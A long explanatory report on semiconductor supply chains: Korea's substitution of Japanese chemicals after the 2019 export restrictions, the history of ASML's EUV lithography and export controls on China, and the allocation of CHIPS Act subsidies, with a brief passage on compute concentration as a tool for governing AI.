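Hydrogen fluoride is the same molecule whoever makes it, so a new supplier mainly has to prove that its product is pure enough, whereas a new photoresist supplier has to match a secret recipe that its rival developed with the customer. South Korea also already had hydrogen fluoride producers, while its photoresist makers mostly served older production processes.

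The way Japan applied the rule widened the gap. Officials examined hydrogen fluoride most strictly because of its link to chemical weapons, so Korean buyers had the most trouble getting the product that Korea could replace most easily. METI granted resist licences faster, and in December 2019 it again allowed three-year bulk licences for some resist transactions. Because resist was arriving from Japan and Belgium, Korean chipmakers had little reason to interrupt production to test resist from an inexperienced Korean supplier. If Japan had held back EUV resist for a year, Korea might have tried much harder to replace it, though several chip lines would probably have stopped first.

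Japanese hydrogen fluoride makers lost the most. Their annual sales to Korea fell from $67 million in 2018 to $8.3 million in 2022. They may have recovered part of this loss elsewhere, since the earlier version of Makioka and Zhang's study found that Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to the United States rose by 94.6 percent. Mizuho Bank thinks the producers could have kept more of their Korean business by supplying it from plants outside Japan, as the resist makers did.

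It also doubted that the lost sales would return after the restrictions ended. Chipmakers' reluctance to change a working process, which had protected Japanese suppliers for years, now protected Soulbrain.

### Korea's materials programme

The Korean government increased its subsidies for domestic production and eased its chemical rules for companies replacing Japanese imports. The Korea Times (2022) reported that Japan's share of Korean imports of 100 important materials, parts and machines tracked by the government fell from 30.9 percent in 2019 to 24.9 percent in 2021. For all materials, parts and equipment, the share was 15.9 percent in 2021, the lowest since the government began recording it in 2001.

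It is difficult to say how much of this the subsidies achieved, because the figures do not show what would have happened without them. The clearest success, Soulbrain's plant, also had financial backing from Samsung. Min Gyo Koo, a public administration scholar at Seoul National University, finds that the programme met very few of the standards that economists now recommend for industrial policy, and writes that its goals and tools were "driven by ideology rather than by science".

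The programme's best idea may have been to help with testing. SK Hynix tried out equipment from the Korean company PSK through an industry association's evaluation project and then began buying it for mass production, according to Asia Economy's *Cumulative Japanese Imports in Materials, Parts, and Equipment Sector Hit Record Low*. The project gave PSK access to a working chip line, which a factory subsidy would not have done.

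Replacing Japanese supplies raised Korea's costs. Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate* reported that a trade professor at Inha University estimated Korea had been paying 110 or 120 won for materials that would otherwise have cost 100. If that applied to all three chemicals, the extra cost would have been at most about $7 million a month, less than 0.1 percent of the value of the exports that depended on them.

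### The end of the restrictions and what remains

Relations improved under President Yoon Suk Yeol. In March 2023, after three days of talks, METI concluded that Korea had strengthened its export controls, and Korea agreed to withdraw its WTO complaint, according to METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023). Japan restored bulk licences for the three chemicals on 23 March. Its trade minister said the controls themselves "have not been lifted", and exporters did still need some kind of licence.

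Japan's share of Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell from 32.2 percent in 2019 to 7.7 percent in 2022. Its share of photoresist imports fell more slowly, from 93.2 percent in 2018 to 65.4 percent in 2024, SemiMedia (2025) reported. The photoresist figures overstate Korea's independence from Japanese suppliers because resist from JSR's Belgian venture counts as Belgian, and resist that Tokyo Ohka Kogyo makes in Korea is not an import.

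Japanese companies have kept expanding in Korea. According to DIGITIMES, JSR was building a plant there in 2024 for metal-oxide EUV resist, the family that includes Inpria's tin-oxide product. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo finished a $73 million plant in Pyeongtaek in September 2026 (Cheng, 2026, *TOK completes KRW101 billion facility in South Korea*). Korean chipmakers gain plants closer to home but still buy from the same companies.

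The Korean company Dongjin Semichem reportedly began mass-producing a new photoresist at the end of 2022, but Digital Today wrote in 2026 that the company was still developing its EUV products. The outlet also found that Korea's dependence on Japan tends to rise again with each more advanced generation of chips, because the Korean substitutes suit the previous generation.

Even suppliers close to their customers still have trouble getting their products tested. In November 2026 SK Hynix was setting aside part of an unfinished floor in its new memory plant at Yongin for companies that were struggling to get their equipment accepted, according to *Korea makes world-class memory chips. Can its suppliers catch up?* (Moon, 2026).

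## Lithography machines: how one supplier emerged and what denying them to China did

South Korea replaced a Japanese chemical in about a year, but ASML and its partners took more than twenty years to turn extreme ultraviolet lithography into a product, and no competitor has done the same. Export controls on ASML's machines are central to the Western effort to limit China's supply of advanced chips. These controls may unintentionally create a second supplier in China.

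### How the machine makes its light

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer, and shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns. When Philips and ASM International founded ASML in 1984, the industry's lamps produced light with a wavelength of 436 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and no lamp produces it.

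ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light from tin. A generator shoots tiny drops of molten tin through a chamber at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each drop, and a stronger one turns it into plasma about 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun, which gives off EUV light. The machine repeats this process 50,000 times a second.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even a very good mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light. After twelve reflections, about 1.4 percent remains (0.7¹²), so the source has to be extremely bright. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's own account, describes how engineers struggled for years to reach 250 watts, the power needed to print 125 wafers an hour.

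Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are a poor but workable substitute for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. They can print very fine patterns if the chipmaker splits one layer into several exposures. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV. The extra steps take more time and materials and create more chances for a defect.

### ASML's own single suppliers

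An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes, has some 100,000 parts, and ships in 40 containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML reportedly makes only 15 percent of it in-house, according to VerWey's 2024 study for a Georgetown University research centre, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. The newsletter writer Winston reports that ASML had 5,100 suppliers in 2025, and that each of the hardest parts to make has only one qualified supplier. Zeiss, a German company, makes all the mirrors, and Trumpf, also German, makes the laser.

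ASML started buying parts from other companies because it could not afford to make its own lenses and much of its other hardware, as Nikon and Canon did. It concentrated on getting those parts to work together. A second supplier of EUV mirrors would probably have meant paying another firm to repeat years of Zeiss's research, for a market of around 50 machines a year.

A second lithography company would therefore help chipmakers less than they hoped if it also bought its mirrors from Zeiss. ASML's suppliers also limit how fast it can grow. In 2022 ASML wanted to raise output from 40 EUV machines a year to around 60, and the head of its EUV factory told Hofman that the main difficulty was suppliers' capacity. It delivered 48 in 2025, although the number of orders may explain part of the shortfall.

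### What changes when the part is expensive

An EUV machine costs $220 million or more, but it prints so many wafers that it adds little to the cost of each chip. Suppose a chipmaker spreads $220 million over five years, or $44 million a year, and runs the machine for 8,000 hours a year at 125 wafers an hour. That gives a million exposures a year at $44 each, so a wafer exposed nine times has about $400 of machine cost. If the wafer yields 30 working processors and an accelerator uses two, the machine adds about $26 to the cost of the accelerator, close to the $30 of film in the earlier example. Three times as many EUV layers would raise this to about $80, still under 0.3 percent of the price of a $30,000 accelerator.

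A 25 percent tariff on the machine would thus add only $7 to $20 to each accelerator, which would hardly affect sales. But the chipmaker would have to pay another $55 million per machine before selling any chips. For a plant with ten machines, that is $550 million, enough to influence which country the company builds in. The American duty on laptop screens in 1991 moved assembly abroad for much the same reason.

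The high price also makes the market more attractive to a newcomer. At $220 million each, 48 machines bring in more than $10 billion a year, so a rival with a fifth of the market would have sales of over $2 billion. The EUV market is clearly large enough to interest a rival, though the market for packaging film might not be. Customers also have a good reason to involve themselves in the supplier's business, and three of them eventually bought part of ASML. The main obstacle is building a machine that works, and neither a tariff nor a price guarantee helps much with that.

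Export controls work better on large lithography machines than on memory chips. Smuggling a 180-tonne machine would be much harder than driving chips over a border, and the buyer would still need specialists to install and maintain it.

### Who paid, and how long it took

American researchers began studying the optics in 1981 for X-ray telescopes and microscopes. Hiroo Kinoshita, of the Japanese telephone company NTT, thought of using the same kind of light to make chips and presented an image in 1986, but his audience did not believe him. AT&T's Bell Laboratories proposed similar research to the US government that year, and the reviewers replied that nobody would ever need to print such small features on silicon.

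Opinion changed over the next few years. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, a government laboratory, proposed a complete lithography system in 1988. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a lithography programme in 1991. Kinoshita later named about 300 people who had made important contributions by 1996, of whom some 225 were in the United States, 45 in Japan and 30 in Europe.

The US Department of Energy then stopped funding the work because of wider budget cuts. Intel paid to keep the researchers together, and in 1997 it set up EUV LLC, a consortium that Motorola, AMD and other chipmakers joined. *Hiroo Kinoshita*, published by the international optics society SPIE, recounts that Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, pounded the table in anger when a colleague first proposed backing EUV. The choice was risky. In 1997, an industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidates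 to replace existing lithography.

EUV LLC paid for all of the government laboratories' EUV research, but the US government still had a say in who could benefit. Members had to use the technology to support American manufacturing, and the government effectively kept Nikon and Canon out. It let ASML join in 1999 in return for promises to build a large American factory, buy 55 percent of the components for its future EUV machines from American suppliers, and share its European research. American policy helped create the single supplier by keeping ASML's two most likely competitors out of the best-funded programme. The consortium's former head later wrote that excluding the Japanese companies had "prevented the development of a robust competitive environment".

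Nikon and Canon might have failed anyway. Japan had its own government-backed consortia, and one reported a prototype in 2002. But Canon had spent years on an X-ray method that it abandoned in 2001, and Nikon worked on an electron-beam method until 2005. Chipmakers also kept finding ways to get more out of DUV, which made EUV less urgent. One conference speaker predicted in 2005 that nobody would make a profit from EUV. Intel tried to keep a second supplier working on EUV by buying $90 million of Nikon's bonds in 2003. Canon gave up on EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011.

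In 2001, ASML bought SVG Lithography, the last American maker of lithography machines. Intel had lobbied for the purchase because it doubted that SVG could deliver an EUV machine. VerWey finds that Intel wanted EUV quickly, whichever country it came from.

ASML shipped its first pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010. It cost $120 million; in 2001, ASML and Nikon had been quoting $15 million to $20 million. By 2012 ASML was short of cash and asked its biggest customers for help. Intel (2012) announced that it would contribute €829 million to research on EUV and larger wafers and buy about €2.5 billion of ASML shares. TSMC and Samsung joined within weeks.

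Only about a quarter of this money went into research, though people sometimes describe all of it as funding for EUV. ASML (2012) put the three companies' research contributions at €1.38 billion. They also paid €3.85 billion for 23 percent of the company, and ASML passed that money on to its other shareholders.

| Who paid | When | How much | What for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 1991–2005 | About $1 billion | Advanced lithography in general |
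| Intel | 1992 | $200 million | Its own EUV research |
| Intel and its EUV LLC partners | From 1997 | $250 million | EUV research at government laboratories |
| Intel, TSMC and Samsung | 2012, over five years | €1.38 billion | Research at ASML |

ASML also spent heavily itself, including $2.5 billion on Cymer, the Californian company developing the light source. The first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. Jos Benschop, who had started ASML's programme in 1997, admitted he had once predicted volume production in 2006. Intel had backed EUV longer than any other chipmaker, but its own manufacturing problems kept it from using the technology in volume until 2023, years after Samsung and TSMC.

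VerWey estimates that research on this scale needs $200 million to $300 million a year for five to ten years. A government could afford that fairly easily, but the money would pay mainly for research. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and consumers could not buy a chip made with this technology until 2019.

### From a withheld licence to the MATCH Act

In 2019, the Dutch government withheld the licence that ASML needed to export an EUV machine to China, and China has still not received one. ASML's promises of 1999 turned out to be useful to Washington because American export rules also cover foreign goods with enough American content. VerWey notes that the 55 percent commitment guaranteed that EUV machines would qualify. Officials in 1999 were trying to protect American manufacturing and were not planning an embargo.

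At first, the United States mostly restricted named companies. Its Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that can receive American goods only with a licence, which officials usually refuse. The department added Huawei in 2019 and later SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and of equipment for making advanced chips, to China as a whole.

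American toolmakers have foreign competitors, so these rules would have been much less effective if allies had kept selling to China. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own licensing rules for chipmaking equipment. The Dutch rules covered ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, which print through a thin layer of water. By November 2026 the restrictions applied to practically every ASML system launched since 2013, according to *ASML* (2026), an article on the Hungarian technology site HardverFokusz.hu.

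US policy has been less consistent on the chips themselves. The Trump administration scrapped a broad Biden-era rule on chip exports in May 2025 and later relaxed controls on some advanced Nvidia processors, while Congress worked on bills to tighten them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that this leaves allies unable to plan.

One of the bills, the MATCH Act, would give allies 150 days to align their controls with American ones. It would cover sales of immersion DUV machines and support for machines already in China (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits*, 2026). The ban on support could hurt Chinese chipmakers more than the ban on sales, because they already own many machines but may struggle to keep them running without ASML.

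The Dutch government rejected the proposed US MATCH Act in November 2026, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop it. If the bill passes, the Netherlands will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relays Reuters' reporting.

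### What China bought and what it can make

Chinese chipmakers bought as many older machines as they could while sales were still legal. China accounted for 49 percent of ASML's system sales in the first half of 2024 and 41 percent over the whole year. Its share fell to 33 percent in 2025, and ASML expects about 20 percent in 2026. HardverFokusz.hu puts Chinese purchases of DUV machines at about $13 billion over 2024 and 2025. It also repeats, without naming its source, an estimate that buyers have stockpiled more than 300 machines, so that number may be well off.

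China may still be investing even though its share of ASML's sales is falling. The AI boom has raised ASML's sales elsewhere, which would lower China's share even if its purchases had stayed the same. Companies that stocked up in 2024 also need fewer machines now. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that Chinese demand remained strong and that new chip plants should support it in 2027 and beyond.

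Stockpiled lithography machines protect a chipmaker for much longer than stockpiled photoresist, because a machine can print wafers for years if maintained. The early purchases have probably weakened the DUV controls a good deal.

China still has no equivalent of EUV. The research group Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and expects SMIC to get no further than roughly a 5-nanometre process before then. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips. An analyst in The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips* points out that a Chinese EUV project would also have to reproduce ASML's network of more than 5,000 suppliers.

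Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its output would equal the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, which Nvidia released in 2022, while Nvidia's would equal about 23 million. Huawei would therefore add less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

In Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) separately estimated the computing power of a single Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on four buildings in satellite images and estimated, from the heat those units could remove, that the computers inside could draw 286 megawatts. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were there. They estimated that the three buildings already running had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, or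 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range is only about 12 percent of Colossus 2. Only two other Chinese sites seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The production figures are better evidence of the national gap, because comparing the largest sites could exaggerate it if Chinese companies spread their chips over more places.

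Both estimates include a lot of foreign hardware. Most of the chips at Horinger are Huawei Ascend 910Cs, and a teardown of the 910C found processors made by TSMC and memory made by Samsung or SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled many of these parts. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Memory therefore currently limits Huawei more than lithography does, and the EUV ban does not account for the whole gap. The ban should matter more from about 2028, because Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to have grown considerably by then, which would leave the weaker performance of each chip as the bigger problem.

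### The cost to American suppliers

Export controls also take customers away from the companies that must obey them. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared American companies whose Chinese customers had landed on a US control list with unaffected companies of similar size in the same industry.

The affected suppliers' share prices fell 2.5 percent more than expected after the announcements, an average loss of $857 million per company and $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell, and banks tightened their lending. Many suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on a list, probably because they feared those customers would pass the goods on.

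The $130 billion is a fall in market value, which reflects what investors expected at the time, and it includes industries other than chipmaking. Most of the data predate the October 2022 rules. The study doesn't estimate the value of slowing China's military or AI development, so it cannot show whether the controls were worth the cost.

Crosignani and colleagues found that, in the three years after an export control, the affected American suppliers did not find new customers at home or in friendly countries. Their Chinese customers did find new Chinese suppliers, and they also bought more from foreign suppliers that the American rules did not cover. The paper gives ASML's sales to China as an example of the latter.

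### Slowing a rival or paying for its substitutes

Supporters of the controls can reply that finding new suppliers was never the goal. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the real contest is over advanced AI, and that chips matter mainly because advanced AI needs enormous computing power. By this standard, the controls have done fairly well so far, since Huawei's output is small and relies partly on foreign parts that it may not be able to get again.

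CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it increased its chip production a hundredfold. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 output. More usefully, the CFR paper warns that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Selling finished chips on that scale would undo much of what withholding lithography machines had achieved.

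Critics think the controls are helping China develop substitutes. An export ban removes, for a Chinese toolmaker, much of what would deter a new maker of packaging film. The foreign incumbent cannot undercut the toolmaker, and Chinese chipmakers have to try the toolmaker's machines because they cannot buy better ones. Filling their orders then gives the toolmaker the experience it lacks.

Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, also in Global Times, reported that ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has said the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development of competing technology. ASML has an obvious interest in that argument, with a fifth of its sales at stake. But something similar happened in South Korea, where Soulbrain won customers that Japanese hydrogen fluoride makers then struggled to win back.

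The argument is stronger for DUV machines than for EUV. DUV is older technology, and a protected home market could plausibly give a Chinese company time to master it. A protected market would help less with EUV, which Nikon gave up on despite decades of lithography experience and an order from Intel. China had also been trying to build its own chip industry well before 2019, so the controls did not cause the whole effort. They probably had more effect on chipmakers, which had little reason to risk their output on Chinese machines while they could buy ASML's.

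Chatham House makes a different objection, that AI developers can get around a shortage of chips by using them more efficiently. It points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built competitive models with fewer resources than its American rivals. This is true up to a point, but American companies can also use efficient methods, and they have far more chips.

How much the substitutes matter depends largely on how soon advanced AI arrives. If the next few years are decisive, holding China back until 2030 could be worthwhile even if it leads to a strong Chinese equipment industry later. If progress takes several decades, Western toolmakers may have lost a large market and gained a lasting competitor for a short delay. China has also retaliated with controls on minerals, which is a drawback in either case.

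### The case for keeping the chain concentrated

Some researchers see an advantage in having so few suppliers. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what could stop governments from restraining AI development if they later decided it was too dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. The plan he examines would ban training AI models with more than a certain amount of computing power and move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres.

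Governments could only enforce this if they knew where new chips were going. That is feasible today because a few factories make almost all advanced AI chips, with equipment and memory from a handful of companies. If production spread to many more places, inspectors would have a much harder time following it. Barnett thinks keeping the supply chain concentrated would be considerably easier than tracking down chips already sold, and that a government that lost track of production would find it difficult to recover.

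In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) warns that this opportunity may not last. A treaty might rely on chips that record how much computing they do, so that inspectors could check a country's reports. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread. If work had started in 2026, they would be common between 2031 and 2034. Epoch AI considers China unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines before about 2030, so China could have them by the time these chips are common.

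Barnett wants production to stay concentrated, which conflicts with efforts to diversify. The United States has begun funding would-be rivals to ASML, and Chatham House wants like-minded countries to spread their digital infrastructure among themselves, arguing that AI is harder to misuse or disrupt when nobody controls every layer of it. Barnett and Chatham House are partly addressing different problems, since Barnett is concerned with whether inspectors can count chips and Chatham House with allies' dependence on American technology.

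For most single-supplier components, adding a second supplier would do little to make accelerators harder to count. A second source of packaging film or glass cloth would not make it harder, because inspectors could still watch the few plants that make and package the chips. Even a second maker of EUV machines in an allied country would add only one more company to monitor. Canon is developing a cheaper alternative to EUV, a machine that stamps circuit patterns into resin, which could provide a second source of lithography machines if it becomes good enough for advanced chips.

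A complete supply chain in a country that refused inspections would be a much bigger problem. Export controls delay this in China but also give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain. Meanwhile, relying on ASML carries its own risk. A serious fire at Zeiss's mirror plant would delay new EUV machines for every chipmaker, because no other company could supply the mirrors.

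## Subsidies for chip plants and the inputs they left out, 2022 to 2026

The CHIPS Act of 2022 gave the US Department of Commerce $39 billion to help companies build chip factories and supplier plants in the United States. Congress was worried about pandemic shortages and the fall in the American share of world chipmaking capacity, from 37 percent in 1990 to 10 percent in 2022. By July 2025 Commerce had promised about 92 percent of its construction grants to chip factories and about 1.5 percent to makers of the materials and equipment those factories use. These shares come from the list of awards in GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor.

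### How the money reaches a factory

The Commerce Department pays each grant in stages. The company spends its own money first and claims some of it back when it reaches a milestone, such as finishing a building or reaching a minimum output. The grants covered between 4.6 and 38.8 percent of each project's expected cost, with a median of 14.2 percent. TSMC and SK Hynix also received loans worth $5.5 billion in total.

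A separate tax credit is worth more to most chipmakers than the grants. It originally returned 25 percent of what a company invested in a qualifying plant. In 2025 Congress raised the rate to 35 percent for buildings and equipment that enter service from 2026, but the company must start construction by the end of 2026. Companies do not compete for the credit as they do for grants.

The hypothetical $200 million film plant described earlier would get $28 million from a grant at the median rate. If it also qualified for the tax credit, it would get another $70 million, and taxpayers would cover almost half the cost. As in the earlier calculation, though, these subsidies would not protect the plant from a price war.

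### Where the grants went

The table counts each project once, under its main product, and leaves out loans and training grants.

| Kind of plant | Grants promised by July 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $28.3 billion | 92.4% |
| Packaging and substrates | $1.48 billion | 4.8% |
| Silicon wafers | $400 million | 1.3% |
| Other materials | $427 million | 1.4% |
| Equipment | $18 million | 0.06% |

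*Commerce CHIPS Act Programs*, from the Commerce Department's inspector general, gives a figure of $1.48 billion for wafers, materials and equipment together. The individual awards add up to $845 million, but even the higher figure is less than 5 percent of the total.

No award went to a maker of packaging film, low-expansion glass cloth, photoresist or complete EUV machines. Two awards came fairly close. Absolics was promised $75 million for a glass-substrate factory in Georgia, and Corning $32 million to make more of the glass used in lithography mirrors and lenses. Together, these awards make up 0.35 percent of the grants. A more generous count that included Amkor's packaging plant in Arizona and Intel's in New Mexico, as possible alternatives to TSMC's packaging, would raise the share to 3.3 percent.

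Most of the materials money, $320 million, was for Hemlock Semiconductor in Michigan, which makes the very pure silicon used in wafers. The smallest award may have been the best bargain. Commerce promised Edwards $18 million toward a factory for dry vacuum pumps, which every chip plant needs and no American factory made, according to NIST's *CHIPS Program Office Awards*. Commerce expects the factory to supply all existing and planned American chip plants for several years. This supports the earlier argument that a new source of a narrow input can be cheap, although Edwards already knew how to make the pumps.

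Commerce has since turned to minerals. Seven of the nine newer projects listed in GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) belong to USA Rare Earth, Crucible Metals and Vulcan Elements, which process minerals or make magnets and gave the government equity in return for funding. Their grants total $537 million, more than all the earlier materials and equipment awards combined. Akimitsu finds that mineral reserves are spread over more countries than refineries are, so subsidising new refineries makes sense. Together with the awards to Absolics and Corning, these grants bring the share for single-supplier inputs to about 2 percent, though many of the magnets will probably go into motors.

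### A tax credit that leaves out chemicals

A facility qualifies for the tax credit only if its primary purpose is making semiconductors or the equipment for making them (KPMG, 2024). Factories that make photoresist or packaging film therefore do not qualify. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical makers, complained that the Treasury's proposed rules failed to support essential materials. SEMI (2026), a trade association for chip suppliers, still lists materials, specialty chemicals and gases among the activities excluded under the final rules.

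The credit's coverage of substrates is less clear. It includes chip packaging, but a company that makes bare substrates and sells them to a packaging plant looks more like a materials supplier.

A $20 billion chip plant can therefore claim up to $7 billion from the credit, while the $200 million film plant gets nothing and has to apply for a grant. Commerce can make up some of the difference with a larger grant. For one project, it paid more than 35 percent of the cost, mainly because the project had national security benefits and could not claim the credit.

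Senators introduced a bill in May 2025 to make materials suppliers eligible for the credit. A House version followed in November and would also extend the credit through 2031. SEMI (2025) supported the House bill and points out that South Korea offers incentives of 20 to 30 percent for qualifying investments across the whole chip supply chain. SEMI's members would benefit from a similar American policy, but the comparison is still useful.

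In mid-November 2026, the American credit was still due to expire at the end of the year. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) argues that letting it expire is the easiest way to stop subsidising data centres. This argument is stronger against helping chip plants, which have plenty of AI customers, than against helping chemical makers that never had the credit.

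### Why small suppliers had trouble getting grants

Commerce's first call for applications, in February 2023, was for chip and packaging plants. In June it added materials and equipment projects costing at least $300 million. Smaller suppliers did not get their own call until September, with up to $500 million, or 1.3 percent of the Act's $39 billion. They submitted 165 concept plans and then 50 full applications. By the end of January 2025, Commerce had promised $30.7 billion to applicants under the first call and nothing to these smaller suppliers.

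In October 2025, Commerce reopened the second call to materials and equipment projects of any size. Its first seven awards were for minerals and magnets.

The programme's targets favoured large plants. Commerce wanted the United States to make about 20 percent of the world's leading-edge logic chips by 2030, up from zero in 2022. It also had targets for packaging, memory and older chips, but none for film or photoresist. A few large factories could meet the logic target and give politicians thousands of jobs to announce, while a film factory would add little to either the target or the job count.

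Commerce also considered whether an applicant had customers, including advance orders and payments. This is a sensible way to protect public money, but a would-be second source has difficulty getting such commitments. A chipmaker will not place large orders for a new material before testing it, and the supplier may need a factory to make the test samples. South Korea's materials programme dealt with part of this problem by helping suppliers test their products on working chip lines.

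Small companies also had to go through much of the same financial, security and environmental review as large ones. Sumika, a subsidiary of Sumitomo Chemical, whose resin plant exploded in 1993, reached a preliminary agreement for $52.1 million in January 2025. It still had no final award in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

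### What an Arizona chip still needs from abroad

TSMC received the most support of any company, with $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans for three plants in Phoenix. Commerce certified the first plant as complete in June 2025. It makes processors on wafers, but an AI accelerator also needs advanced packaging, and the lines for TSMC's version, CoWoS, are in Taiwan. Until a suitable American packaging plant opens, accelerator wafers from Phoenix generally have to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging.

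Amkor is building the most obvious alternative in Peoria, near Phoenix, with $407 million in federal support. In 2025 it changed sites within the city and delayed the start of production from 2027 to 2028. Intel's subsidised packaging plant in New Mexico is another possibility, though a chip designer would have to adapt its package to Intel's process and retest it.

SK Hynix is building a plant in Indiana to package high-bandwidth memory, with a $458 million grant. When the company announced the project in 2024, it planned to start production in the second half of 2028. The plant will stack and connect memory chips but not make them, so the chips will still have to come from elsewhere.

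Even after both packaging plants open, an accelerator made in Phoenix will depend on the same ASML machines, Japanese resist, Ajinomoto film and Nittobo glass cloth as one made in Taiwan. If Japan stopped selling EUV resist, a stockpile would not keep the Phoenix plant running for long, because resist spoils within months.

Before 2028, the Arizona plants only partly protect AI chip buyers from a blockade of Taiwan, because a blockade would cut off the packaging lines there.

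### Paying for a way around the bottleneck

A few subsidies have gone directly to companies trying to replace a single-supplier part. The Commerce Department awarded $150 million to xLight, which wants to make EUV light with a particle accelerator instead of drops of molten tin. The government will receive equity in return.

xLight's award is less than 1.5 percent of ASML's annual EUV sales. By VerWey's estimate of what research on this scale costs, it would last six to nine months. xLight is developing only the light source, which is easier than reproducing the whole machine, but success would not end the dependence on ASML. The light source would be useless without a lithography machine, which would still need Zeiss's mirrors.

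Absolics is trying to replace the substrate's core with a sheet of glass. This could reduce the need for Nittobo's cloth, which stiffens conventional cores. The wiring layers on top would generally still need insulating film, so Ajinomoto would probably remain a supplier. The $75 million factory grant is less than 1 percent of the substrate market's annual sales, which exceed $10 billion. It could be enough to show whether the process works, but not to supply the industry.

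Absolics was also one of three recipients of $100 million packaging research awards in January 2025. Commerce began reconsidering all three that May. One recipient completed further milestones without being paid for them and stopped work in February 2026. Commerce terminated another award in April, before paying anything, and the third recipient had not received any money either. GAO does not say which recipient was Absolics.

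Commerce also cancelled $7.8 billion of awards from the wider research programme's $11 billion budget, including an $825 million EUV research centre in New York. Companies need several years to develop and qualify a new material, so they have good reason to worry about a funder that changes its plans after a few months.

Commerce has used some of the money for new awards, including $500 million for SandboxAQ to use AI to look for chip materials. That is more than the $445 million the department had promised to all five materials and equipment factories by July 2025. SandboxAQ may find a useful substitute, but someone would still have to build a plant to make it and persuade chipmakers to test it.

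### Japan's and Europe's choices

Japan has subsidized materials more directly. Under its 2022 economic security law, the government can pay up to a third of the cost of plants for chip materials and equipment. It approved up to ¥75 billion, around $500 million, for wafer production at SUMCO, and up to ¥40.5 billion for substrates at Ibiden. The SUMCO grant alone is larger than the five American materials and equipment awards combined. It equals roughly 5% of annual world wafer sales, which are a little over $10 billion.

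These grants mostly strengthen companies that already lead their markets, so customers still depend on the same firms and on Japan's export rules. The Japanese government has little reason to fund a foreign competitor, so a buyer that wants a supplier outside Japan will have to find other funding.

European governments have concentrated their subsidies on chip plants. Germany offered Intel nearly €10 billion for a plant in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled the project in 2025 for lack of demand. A TSMC-led plant in Dresden went ahead with €5 billion in German aid.

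### How much companies would have built anyway

For each American project, the Commerce Department estimated the profit a company would make without a grant and how much more it would need to go ahead. Many of the figures came from the applicants, who could get a larger grant by understating their profits. Commerce therefore required 27 of the 40 projects to share any profits above a threshold, but it set the thresholds so high that it generally did not expect to collect.

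TSMC started building its first Arizona plant before the Act passed and still received a $2.9 billion award for it. Some of that money probably rewarded an investment that would have happened anyway. But companies may also have built early because they expected a subsidy. Erten and colleagues (2026), in a working paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that chip companies began hiring in anticipation of federal money as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill. A comparison that starts in August 2022 would miss this early hiring. However, a study of hiring cannot show which factories exist only because of the Act.

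The subsidies also seem to have mattered to TSMC and GlobalFoundries, at least for timing. TSMC postponed its second Arizona plant in January 2024, citing uncertainty about its grant as one reason. GlobalFoundries reportedly waited for the Act to pass before submitting plans for a plant in New York.

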